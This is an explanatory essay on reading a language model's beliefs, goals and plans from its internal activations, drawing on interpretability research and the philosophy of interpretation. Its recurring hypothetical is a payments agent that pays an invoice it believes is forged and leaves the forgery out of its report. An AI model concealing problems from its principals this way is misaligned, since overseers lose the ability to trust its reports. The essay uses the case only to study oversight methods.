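# Radical Interpretability: Reading a Mind's Internal State as It Thinks

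## What a neural network exposes to a reader

Radical interpretability is the idea of working out what a mind believes, wants and plans from its physical structure and the flow of information through it, while it is thinking, and well enough for someone to predict and audit it. The phrase is Adam Ford's. Ford is a futurologist and data architect, and Skepticon, a conference for sceptics, lists him as an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He sets the idea against ordinary interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. Ordinary interpretability asks why a system did one particular thing, such as turning down a loan application. The radical version would read off the beliefs, goals and plans behind the system's conduct in general, including conduct that has not happened yet. (Ford carries the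 thought on to treaties and arms races between minds that can inspect one another.)

Few people besides Ford use the phrase "radical interpretability", but many share its aim. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for describing AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are stances towards a claim, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Someone who believes it is hot and someone who wishes it were hot have the same concept in mind but will dress differently. Chalmers argues that knowing a system's goals and its model of the world is crucial for AI safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, hopes for more practical benefits. Looking inside a model might show what dangerous knowledge it has, and might let developers block every jailbreak, the tricks users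 employ to get round its safeguards. *Intentional design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses guiding "the new minds we're building" to share human values. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede agree that researchers have started looking inside models for something like beliefs, desires and intentions, but think the methods are too fragile for the job.

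Language models are the natural place to start, because whoever holds a model's files can see every number inside it.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Suppose someone types "She left her umbrella on the" and the model has to continue the sentence.

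The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are probably six, one per word. It then swaps each token for a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. From this point on the model keeps one running list at each of the six positions, and researchers call that list the residual stream. The layers come next, often several dozen of them in sequence. Each layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

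new stream = old stream + what the layer computed

Each layer has an attention mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions, so the residual stream at "the" can hold information about umbrellas even though the word itself has nothing to do with them. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. The residual stream at "the" after layer 20 is one activation, and the stream there after layer 21 is another.

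An Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the residual stream as a shared memory whose contents change from layer to layer. At the first layer, the stream at each position encodes little more than which token is there. By the last layer, a single multiplication by a fixed grid of weights, the unembedding matrix, extracts the model's prediction as one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "Bus" and "train" presumably get high probabilities here, and "photosynthesis" a low one. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

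The user sees only the sampled tokens, but a reader (the person, program or model interpreting the network) can also see all the computation that led to them.

### A complete record of unlabelled numbers

Since all of this is arithmetic on a computer, the operator can save any intermediate result, at any layer, to the last digit. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for a living brain. The operator can also repeat a run. The weights do not change after training, so the same tokens produce the same activations. The only randomness is in drawing each token, and the operator can record the random-number generator's seed and reuse it. Computer chips round slightly differently when they add the same numbers in a different order, so repeating a run exactly takes some care with the settings. An outsider who uses the model through a company's website has none of this access.

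In a model of realistic size, with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,000 numbers wide, the six tokens above produce about 3.8 million numbers in the residual stream alone. None of them is labeled. Programmers wrote the training procedure, and that procedure found the weights, so no design document explains what the 412th number at layer 20 stands for.

A single number in an activation may well stand for nothing by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues this as follows. If we apply a reversible linear transformation to all the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, and build the reverse transformation into the weights that come next, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the lists look completely different. So there is no reason to expect any one slot to be special in this kind of representation, which the paper says includes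 the residual stream. If the activation holds meaning, we should look for it in combinations of slots.

### Features, and why they overlap

The usual name for such a meaningful combination is a feature: a direction or pattern in a network's activations that stands for something, such as a concept. "Direction" is meant geometrically. A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and an arrow from the origin to that point has a direction; a list of 8,000 numbers works the same way in a space that nobody can picture. On this view an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

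h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, the w's are the directions and the f's are the strengths. The best-known evidence comes from word representations. Subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", though Elhage and colleagues note that this finding has critics. Researchers have since reported features for the length of a line of text in characters, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and the awareness of being tested.

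The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula makes it look. Elhage and colleagues did not want to restrict the word to concepts that humans understand, because a network might, for example, detect a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. Their working definition of a feature was a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. (They use "neuron" to mean a single slot in a layer where the arithmetic treats the slots individually.) They admit that the definition is slightly circular.

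In language models, it seems rare for a feature to have a neuron to itself. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network much harder to read. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network that tolerates a little overlap can use them. These extra directions are useful because, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes, there are vastly more potential concepts than neurons.

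Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks trained on made-up data. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can overlap because they seldom occur together, which limits how often they interfere with each other.

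Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to see what this does to a reader. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through the case, and the arithmetic is small enough to do by hand. Let the concepts be rain, France and contracts, and give them three arrows of length 1, each 120° from the next:

- rain: (1, 0)
- France: (−0.5, 0.87)
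- contracts: (−0.5, −0.87)

To find how much of a concept an activation contains, the reader multiplies the activation by that concept's arrow, slot by slot, and adds up the products. Because the arrows overlap, an activation that contains only rain also gives negative amounts of France and of contracts. A simple remedy is to set negative results to zero.

| What is present | Activation | Raw readout (rain, France, contracts) | After setting negatives to zero |
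|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Rain and France, each at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readout is exact at any strength. When two are present, it identifies the right ones but at half their true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when no concept is present. No readout method can recover the concepts then, because the activation no longer contains the information. For the same reason, adding equal amounts of all three concepts to any state does not change the activation.

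When features don't collide in this way, how well they can be read depends a lot on the reader's method. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two features share a single number. The first pushes it up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1. A reader who takes positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second is wrong only when both are present. If each is present one time in a hundred, independently of the other, that reader accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best strictly linear reader, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another, never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are. So a poor score on a linear test doesn't prove that a feature is absent, because a slightly different test might recover it almost perfectly.

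How far the toy cases carry over to large models is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise. Researchers know the directions in a toy model, but in a trained language model they have to estimate them with tools such as probes (small classifiers that detect one property) or sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of features). These estimates can be wrong in ways that the formula for h does not show.

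### Recording against intervening

Suppose a reader trains a classifier on the activation at "the" in the umbrella sentence, and it correctly outputs "rain". This shows that the activation contains information about rain, but not that the network uses it. Umbrellas and rain go together in the training text, so the information might be present without affecting whether the next word is "bus" or "train". Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, also asks what it means for a pattern to be in the brain, or in the model, rather than in the tool that detects it. A powerful enough classifier could work out "rain" itself from simpler information in the activation, so researchers deliberately keep their probes weak.

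The other remedy is to intervene. The reader runs the sentence once and saves the scores for the next token. Then the reader runs it again, stops at some layer, changes the activation along the rain direction, and lets the remaining layers finish. If w is the rain arrow, with length 1, the two common edits are

- removal: h − (h·w)w
- amplification: h + aw, where a sets how hard to push

The second run is otherwise identical to the first, so any difference in the scores comes from the edit. This kind of controlled experiment is hard to do on a person, because someone who has already heard a sentence can't hear it as new again. Editing is a stronger test than recording because it can show that a perfectly legible feature has no effect, which recording cannot.

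The most famous intervention is probably Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and amplified it. The model then brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, which makes it hard to argue that the pattern existed only in the tool used to find it. But the demonstration is better evidence of what the feature can do when strongly amplified than of what it normally does, because amplification produces activations that normal text might never cause.

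Superposition also means that removing one feature can alter another. In the three-concept example, an activation that contains only France is (−0.5, 0.87). Removing the rain direction from it changes the first number from −0.5 to zero and lowers the readout for France from 1 to 0.75, even though rain was never present. If the model's behaviour then changed, a reader might attribute the change to rain when the weaker France signal caused it. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a feature was idle because removing it changed nothing, when another part of the network carried the same information.

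Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, an activation lets someone guess a feature's value better than they could without it. Higher levels include recovering the feature's direction and showing that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The top level requires an account that correctly predicts how changes not used to build it will affect the network's internals and behaviour. Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the others. For example, a reader can recover a feature's value without identifying its direction, and can identify the direction without knowing how the network uses it.

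## What counts as reading a mind

People read minds in the everyday sense all the time, as when a waiter notices a customer glancing at the door and brings the bill. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, a paper on mental privacy, uses "mind reading" for any attempt to understand mental states, including by watching behaviour, and "brain reading" for attempts that rely on brain measurements. Radical interpretability resembles brain reading because the reader works from the inside. Neither term specifies how much the reader has to find out. Someone who can tell from a scan that a person is looking at a face knows something about that person's mind, and so would someone with a printout of everything the person believes. Comparing methods requires a stricter definition.

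### Six requirements

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One afternoon the agent compares the bank details on an invoice with those on file and comes to believe that the invoice is a forgery. It also wants to finish the day's payments by five o'clock. Reporting the forgery would hold up the whole batch, so the agent plans to pay the invoice and leave the forgery out of its daily summary. (Some philosophers deny that an AI system can believe or want anything. The example takes for granted that it can.)

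A reader is reading this agent's mind if it works from the agent's structure and internal activity and produces a list of entries that meets six requirements:

- content: each entry gives what the state is about, as a complete claim
- attitude: each entry shows whether the agent believes the claim, wants it to be true, intends to make it true or is merely considering it
- process: each entry gives what caused the state and what the state will cause
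- coverage: the list includes all the states that matter for the reader's purpose
- faithfulness: the entries match what the agent actually computes
- timeliness: the entries arrive while the thinking is going on, or soon enough for someone to act on them ("real time" has several meanings)

Meeting any five of these doesn't guarantee meeting the sixth. For example, a list could be right about everything else but give only the concepts involved in an intention, such as *pay*, *invoice* and *forged*. The agent might intend to pay the forged invoice or to avoid paying it. In Chalmers's blunter example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, which could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

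If the list gives claims without attitudes, one entry might be "the payment goes out by five", with an accurate note that the manager's email prompted it and that it led the agent to look up the bank's cut-off time. The agent might have looked up the time because it wants to pay by five, or because it wants to know how long it has to stop the payment. A reader could probably tell which from a longer record of causes and effects, because part of what makes something a desire is what it leads a system to do. Attitude and process overlap in that sense, but a reader who sees only a step or two of the process needs both.

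Process can fail alone. Suppose the agent also wants to stay on good terms with this supplier. The list correctly includes the belief, both wishes and the plan to pay, but doesn't show how they are connected. If the agent plans to pay because of the deadline, it would probably report a forgery that arrived at nine in the morning. If it plans to pay to keep the supplier's goodwill, it would pay that forgery too. So an auditor who knows exactly what the agent believes and wants still can't predict whether it will pay the next forgery.

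Coverage fails if even one entry is missing, such as the plan to keep the forgery out of the summary. The other entries are still true, but an auditor relying on them would wrongly expect the agent to report the forgery at the end of the day. Faithfulness fails if the list has every entry it should, plus an equal number that the reader made up because they sounded like what a payments agent would think. A faithful entry can describe a mistaken belief. If the invoice is genuine and the supplier has only changed banks, "believes that the invoice is forged" is still correct because it describes what the agent believes. A flawless list that arrives the next morning could help the police, but it would be too late to stop the payment.

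Faithfulness and coverage pull against each other, much as accuracy and completeness do in a web search. As a first approximation,

faithfulness = real states on the list ÷ all entries on the list

coverage = relevant states on the list ÷ all relevant states the subject has

If the agent has 20 relevant states and the reader lists 12, of which 9 are real, faithfulness is 75% (9 of 12) and coverage is 45% (9 of 20). Both measures are needed because a reader could avoid errors by listing nothing, or leave no belief out by listing every conceivable belief and its opposite, most of which would be wrong. These percentages also treat all states as equally important, so a reader that finds 19 of the 20 states has 95% coverage even if the one it misses is the agent's plan to hide a forgery.

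### A log of thoughts

The closest thing to this definition in the literature is what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which means describing a system by its propositional attitudes. It goes a step beyond what he calls conceptual interpretability, which means finding concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concrete challenge he sets is thought logging, which means building a second system that takes in the algorithmic facts about an AI system, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and lists the AI system's attitudes as they change.

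His sample log, which he describes as ultra-simple, comes from a game of chess and has four entries:

| Entry | Attitude | Claim | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal | the system wins this game | |
| 2 | judgement, credence 0.8 | moving the queen to f8 will win | |
| 3 | goal | the system moves the queen to f8 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | action | the system moves the queen to f8 | 3 |

Credence is the system's own degree of confidence. If the system has a credence of 0.8 that this move will win, but moves like it win only half the time, the system is overconfident, but a log that records its credence as 0.8 is still right. The idea of attaching degrees to entries goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in the 1970s asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about them.

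The column of reasons, which is not in the sample, illustrates an extension that Chalmers calls reason logging. The log links a later attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. This link has to be causal. Entry 3 follows sensibly from entries 1 and 2, but if the system copied the move from a famous game in its training data, it would be false to list them as its reasons. A second extension, mechanism logging, would record the internal parts responsible, such as an attention mechanism that brought in the opposing king's position. Chalmers expects reasons to be more useful to ordinary people and mechanisms to scientists. With both extensions, the log could include everything under content, attitude and process.

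Some states won't fit neatly in the log's column of claims. A mouse's knowledge of places, for example, is something like a map rather than a sentence. Chalmers counts such states as attitudes in a generalised sense, and thinks a log might need new notation for contents that human languages can't express.

He also concedes that a complete log may be impossible, because a system may have infinitely many attitudes. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or pigs can fly, and any other claim could replace "pigs can fly". One remedy is to log only *occurrent* attitudes, the ones active at the moment. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is *dispositional*, meaning that it is inactive but could be activated. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional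 ones in the weights. Alternatively, the log could keep only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or a user could search for all attitudes that meet a certain criterion.

Each of these remedies leaves a gap. The payments agent may have a general disposition to hide problems that cause delays. A log of active states would not show it until something activated it, such as a forged invoice, though that might still be early enough. Ranking attitudes by significance requires somebody to decide what is significant before seeing which attitudes are there. A search finds only what matches the query, so it may suit an auditor with a particular worry better than one who doesn't know what to look for.

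The example of the pigs also shows why a list of attitudes is not enough. One network might store the fact about Paris and work out the longer claim when asked, while another might store the longer claim separately. The list of beliefs would be the same for both. But if someone edits the fact about Paris, the first network will give up the longer claim and the second may not, so predicting the effect of the edit requires knowing how the network arrives at the longer claim.

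None of the methods David Chalmers reviewed produces a systematic, continuous record of a system's relevant attitudes, according to *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a news article in The Decoder about the proposal. His review dates from January 2025, so newer methods need to be judged separately. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

### Recording, predicting, detecting, explaining and asking

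Several other activities, including recording, can be mistaken for reading a mind. An experiment on a computer chip shows how far recording can fall short. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) treated a processor from early home computers as if it were a brain. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the chip's state. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

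In one test, Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any of 1,565 made no difference, and the remaining few hundred mattered for only some of the games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was a "Donkey Kong transistor". They concluded that unlimited data is in no way sufficient for understanding. The chip can be understood, since engineering students learn how it works, but these methods didn't get from the states of transistors to the registers and instructions that an engineer would talk about.

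Predicting what a system will do doesn't require access to its internal state. A neighbour may predict to the minute when a woman will leave for work without knowing what her job is. If she loses the job, the prediction fails and the neighbour doesn't know why. Chalmers accepts that a purely algorithmic description of an AI system will often predict its actions better than a description in terms of beliefs and goals. He values the description in terms of beliefs and goals because people can understand it, and because it supplies reasons and reveals general patterns that someone looking only at the arithmetic might miss.

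Detecting one property is closer to reading a mind, but much narrower. Brain-computer interfaces let people control devices through brain activity. *Several inaccurate or erroneous conceptions and misleading propaganda about brain-computer interfaces* explains that these devices identify a user's intentions through stimuli or mental tasks that the designers chose beforehand, and cannot read random thoughts. A probe on a language model has the same limit. A probe for deception might be right 99 times out of 100 without revealing what the deception is about. More probes would help, but each would detect only a property that somebody had thought to look for.

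An explanation given after the event, such as a bank's reasons for refusing a loan, starts from something the system did and works backwards. It may be accurate, but people only ask for explanations of things that happened. If the payments agent considered emptying the company's account and then dropped the idea, a reading would show that it had considered this, while an explanation of the day's payments would probably leave it out.

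A reader can also ask the subject what it is thinking and use the answer as evidence, including a model's reports about itself, but has to check the answer against the internal state. The philosopher Tim Bayne observes in *How to read minds* that people know their own minds by introspection and other people's from what they do and say, and that brain imaging offers another way in. The payments agent's own account would be weak evidence, since hiding the forgery is part of its plan. Even an honest subject can report only what it notices, and perhaps only after a delay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether people introspect their present state or the one just before it may depend on which theory of introspection is right.

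### Three borderline cases

Suppose someone copies all of the payments agent's files and runs the copy on the same inputs with the same random seed. The copy does exactly what the original does. If its owner can run it on tomorrow's invoices tonight, the owner can predict tomorrow's payments perfectly, which no current interpretability method can do. But the owner still doesn't know what the agent believes or wants. Jonas and Kording were in a similar position with their simulated chip.

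A perfect copy of the agent gives its owner perfect predictions, but only for the inputs the owner tries. If a certain phrase would make the agent start stealing, it would do the same to the copy, but someone would have to find the phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Someone who could read the rule in the agent's weights would know which phrase to try. A perfect copy therefore fully meets the timeliness requirement but fails on content, attitude and process. It is still very useful to a reader, who can stop it, edit it and run it again without disturbing the original.

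The second case, from the philosophy of mind, is the autocerebroscope, a device that Herbert Feigl (1967) imagined in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, an essay first published in 1958. Its user might attend to her growing anger while a screen showed a live, magnified picture of the nerve currents in her brain. If mind and brain correspond as Feigl supposed, the activity on the screen would intensify as her anger did. He thought this would be the most direct evidence conceivable for his view that experiences are identical with certain brain processes.

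The screen on its own is only a recording. A stranger looking at it would see shifting patterns, but the user can tell which ones go with anger because she feels angry when they appear. After enough sessions she could compile a dictionary of patterns and feelings, which the stranger could use to read her. Researchers train a probe in roughly the same way, using activations for which they already know the right answer. But her dictionary would have no entries for states she never noticed, and an auditor might care about those most. Feigl thought that introspection alone gives only "extremely crude and sketchy information" about what the brain is doing.

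His examples also require the device to show little about the content of thoughts. Anger and melodies swell and fade, and it's easy to imagine a pattern on a screen doing the same, but a belief about an invoice doesn't. Feigl considered it a glaring mistake to identify what a thought is about with anything in the brain, because he regarded what a thought is about as a question for semantics. He allowed that the experience of having the thought might be a brain process. So even a perfected autocerebroscope might not show its user what her beliefs were about.

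When a user watches her own brain on a screen, the watching can also change what the screen shows. If she sees that she is angry, she may feel embarrassed and calm down, and the screen will then show a calmer brain. The picture can be prompt and accurate throughout. Scientific American's *Being John Malkovich* describes this as a "strange loopiness", because the brain on the screen is producing the mind that watches it. An outside reader avoids this effect only as long as the subject doesn't find out what the reader has seen.

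The third case is a programmer stepping through code as it runs. Suppose the code controls a thermostat and has one variable for the room temperature, which is 60 degrees, and another for the target, which is 70. A debugger shows both values. The variable names supply the content, and the next line, which turns on the heating when the room is colder than the target, shows that the 60 works like a belief and the 70 like a goal. The programmer can see every variable and pause the program at any point, so the case meets all six requirements. Chalmers is willing to credit a thermostat with representations and goals in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Anyone who disagrees can say that the programmer is reading a very simple machine. The variable names are only a convention, however. If someone had swapped them throughout the code, the heating would work as before, so a careful programmer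 looks at what the code does with each value.

The same programmer could step through the program that runs a language model, which is fairly short, and understand every line. But largely the same lines run whether the model is writing a sonnet or planning to hide a forgery, and the difference is in the unlabelled activations. The thermostat has an unreadable level too. Someone watching its transistors while its code ran would understand about as little as the neuroscientist with the video-game chip, even though the machine is doing the same thing. A reader therefore needs to find a level of description at which the states have content, and the thermostat's programmers built that level on purpose.

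### Minimums and degrees

*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs) first sets out the conditions a technology must satisfy to count as mind reading, then develops a separate metric for how well it does the job. The same split is useful for AI. Two of the six requirements, content and attitude, have a minimum, so a method that never produces a complete claim with an attitude attached isn't reading a mind, however fast or accurate it is. Beyond that minimum, all six requirements are matters of degree.

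| Requirement | A weak reading | A strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Content | something is wrong with an invoice | this invoice is a forgery |
| Attitude | separates beliefs from goals | also separates intentions and mere suppositions, and gives credences |
| Process | gives the immediate cause | traces the steps from the bank details to the payment and beyond |
| Coverage | finds a single belief | finds every state that matters for the purpose |
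| Faithfulness | beats guessing | is right nearly every time, including about unusual states |
| Timeliness | arrives after the act | arrives before the act, with time to stop it |

A method that correctly recovered one belief an hour, along with its causes, would therefore count as mind reading, though with very poor coverage. The same may be true of brain decoding, which *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* describes as reaching fragments of mental states and never the whole mind. A method that identified millions of active concepts but no claims would not meet the minimum for mind reading, though it might be far more useful.

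A high score on one requirement doesn't make up for a low score on another. The payments agent's employer gains nothing from a log that is 99% faithful if it arrives a day late. Coverage is probably the hardest of the six to score. A reader can test faithfulness one entry at a time, by editing the state and checking whether the entry changes with it. Measuring coverage requires dividing by the number of relevant states the subject has, and nobody knows that number for a large language model.

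## Whether beliefs and goals are there to be read

A reader can only find beliefs and goals that exist. The case for thinking that a mind is readable in principle is a short argument:

1. The physical facts about a system fix what it believes and wants.
2. A reader can have the physical facts.
3. So a reader can work out what the system believes and wants.

The argument can use "believes" and "wants" in the broad sense that Chalmers applies to thermostats, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. The argument has problems even when applied to people.

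### Karl and the physical facts

In the classic version of the problem, Lewis (1974) supposes in *Radical Interpretation* that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him. We know the mass and charge of each of his particles, the light and sound that have reached him, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. From these facts we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean.

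Lewis assumes that the physical facts fix what Karl believes, wants and means, in the sense that two physically identical Karls could not differ in any of these. He calls this a minimal materialism, partly because he would count astral bodies among the physical facts if people turned out to have them. The assumption allows for vagueness. If nothing physical settles whether Karl loves his brother, the question has no answer for either Karl.

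It matters which physical facts go on the list. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) discusses a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its circuits counts as having a particular number in a register because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If the state doesn't do its usual job in one defective unit, Lewis would still say that the unit has the number in its register. He thinks Karl's beliefs work the same way, so they depend a little on what goes on in other people. Beliefs can also depend on geography. Pierre has heard of a pretty city called Londres, and so he believes that London is pretty. If the city he had heard called Londres had been Bristol, his belief would have been about Bristol, even with no difference in his head.

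So someone who has every weight and activation of a language model may still lack some of the facts that fix what its states are about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers lets the interpreter also start from the network's history and the relevant facts about its surroundings. A reader could much more plausibly have all these facts about a network than about Karl, because nobody will ever list Karl's particles. But the calculator example raises a problem when a company trains an existing model further for a new job. Should a reader interpret a state by what it does in the original model or in the altered one? Lewis admits that it can be unclear which kind a subject belongs to, and that the subject's attitudes are indeterminate where the choice of kind gives conflicting answers.

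Even a reader with all the facts can't necessarily derive the rest. The physical facts about the people of an ancient city fix what their inscriptions meant, but a complete list of particles would be no use to an archaeologist who had no rule for getting from particles to meanings. Lewis says openly that he isn't asking how anyone could find out what Karl believes. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising it. (A reader who had the right rule might also find the calculation too long to finish, which is a separate problem.)

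### The rules for interpreting Karl

Lewis proposes six principles as the rule and regards them as common-sense platitudes about people. Two of them do most to determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Under the principle of charity, we should interpret Karl as believing roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence, and wanting roughly what we would want if we had his beliefs. Under the rationalization principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Lewis would spell this out with decision theory, on which the action Karl takes should have the highest expected value, given his beliefs and desires, of any open to him.

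The other four principles involve language. Karl and his neighbours try to speak truly and expect the same of each other. His language follows rules that someone could write down in a finite space. He normally says what he believes, unless he has a reason for secrecy. And his beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

A small calculation shows why rationalization needs help from charity. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. Here are two readings of him, with the values he places on each outcome:

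| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain, in Karl's view | 90% | 10% |
| Takes the umbrella, rain | −1 | −9 |
| Takes the umbrella, no rain | −1 | −1/9 |
| Leaves the umbrella, rain | −3 | −27 |
| Leaves the umbrella, no rain | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value of taking it** | −1 | −1 |
| **Expected value of leaving it** | −2.7 | −2.7 |

In reading A, Karl expects rain and would rather not get wet. In reading B, he expects a dry day, but everything that happens to him in the rain matters nine times as much, and everything that happens on a dry day matters a ninth as much. Both readings explain the umbrella. The same scaling works for any other action, including a bet on the weather, so no choice Karl could make would distinguish the readings. The principle of charity favors reading A, because Karl has seen the clouds and heard the forecast and so ought to think rain is likely.

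This is a poor tool for auditing an AI system, because the auditor starts by assuming that the system wants roughly what people want, which is what the audit needs to check. Lewis's improved version allows for Karl's upbringing, but his interpreters still look for basic values that they share with him.

Access to the system's internal state can partly replace the principle of charity. If the system stores a figure for the chance of rain, and uses it to decide both whether to take an umbrella and whether to water the garden, then a reader has a reason to say 90% that doesn't depend on assuming shared values. But the umbrella decision requires only the *products* of chance and value, which are the same in both columns (taking the umbrella in the rain contributes −0.9 either way). A system could store only these products. It would then contain no separate belief about rain to find, and both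 readings would describe it equally well.

### When two readings fit everything

The reader could ask Karl how likely he thinks rain is, but would need to know what Karl's words mean to understand the answer. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who gave radical interpretation its name, argues in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) that an interpreter can't know a speaker's beliefs in detail before understanding the language, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. If a man points at a magpie and says "crow", he may have mistaken the bird for a crow, or he may use "crow" to mean magpie.

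W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson, thought that some choices of this kind have no right answer. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his best-known example. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. A translator could translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" also fits, because wherever there is one there is the other. To decide between them, the translator could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. But if the words translated as "is the same as" mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes on either translation. The translator can always keep a strange translation of one word by changing the translation of another.

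Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem that the rest of science doesn't. Even if two translators accepted the same complete theory of the physical world, he argued, they could still translate the speaker differently, and no physical fact would decide between them. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that if he were right, people wouldn't know what they themselves mean.

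The threat to mind reading is smaller than it looks. Quine allowed his translators only the speaker's observable behaviour, mainly which sentences he would agree to, but someone reading a network can also see how it arrives at its answers. The two translations of "gavagai" also predict the same behaviour, so an auditor could use either. If one reading implied that the speaker would pay a forged invoice and the other that he would report it, what he did with the next forged invoice would be evidence about which was right.

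Lewis concedes to Quine that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts. He also accepts that when no reading satisfies every principle perfectly, several imperfect readings may be equally good, and he mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. A chatbot that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next might be a similar case. But Lewis doesn't accept that two readings could both satisfy every principle *perfectly* and still disagree about what someone believes. He says that anyone who proved this was possible would have proved that a principle was missing.

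Lewis calls this a credo, and the label fits, because counterexamples can't refute a theory that can always add a principle to answer them. The umbrella case also shows how heavily the theory may have to rely on the added principle. His later advice is more useful to an auditor. If several readings tie for best, one option is to attribute to the subject only the attitudes that all of them include.

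### Sentences in the brain

A belief can be definite without being stored in a form that a reader could look up. Daniel Dennett raised this problem with the example of an art critic called Sam, who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Perhaps Sam knows that they are bad and wants to help his son, or perhaps love keeps him from seeing that they are bad. He would always deny the first explanation, so his behaviour can't show which is true. It might seem that a brain scientist could find out by learning how Sam's brain records the beliefs he admits to, then using that knowledge to decode any belief he hides.

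Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, calls the idea behind this plan the brain-writing hypothesis. He finds it tempting but suspects it is incoherent. His first worry is that people have endlessly many beliefs, such as that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and the brain can't store a sentence for each. It might store a core of a hundred thousand sentences and deduce the others when it needs them. But the part that deduces them has to know which sentences to fetch and what follows from them. If that knowledge is also stored in sentences, another part is needed to use those, and the regress never ends. Some of the brain's knowledge must therefore be built into the way it works.

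Having a belief also requires having many related beliefs. Dennett imagines a scientist who rewires Tom's brain to insert the belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". In a bar, a friend asks Tom what his brother is called. If Tom is still rational, he will realise that he has no brother. If he isn't, he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In neither case has he acquired the belief. A sentence can also be stored in someone's memory without being a belief. Dennett remembers a line from Chekhov, "Balzac was married in Berditchev". He would answer "Berditchev" if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he doesn't count the sentence among his beliefs.

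Even if the scientist could read Sam's dying thought, and it was that he had fathered a great artist, Sam might have been deceiving himself, so both explanations would still be possible. Dennett ends up doubting that there must be a fact about which one is true.

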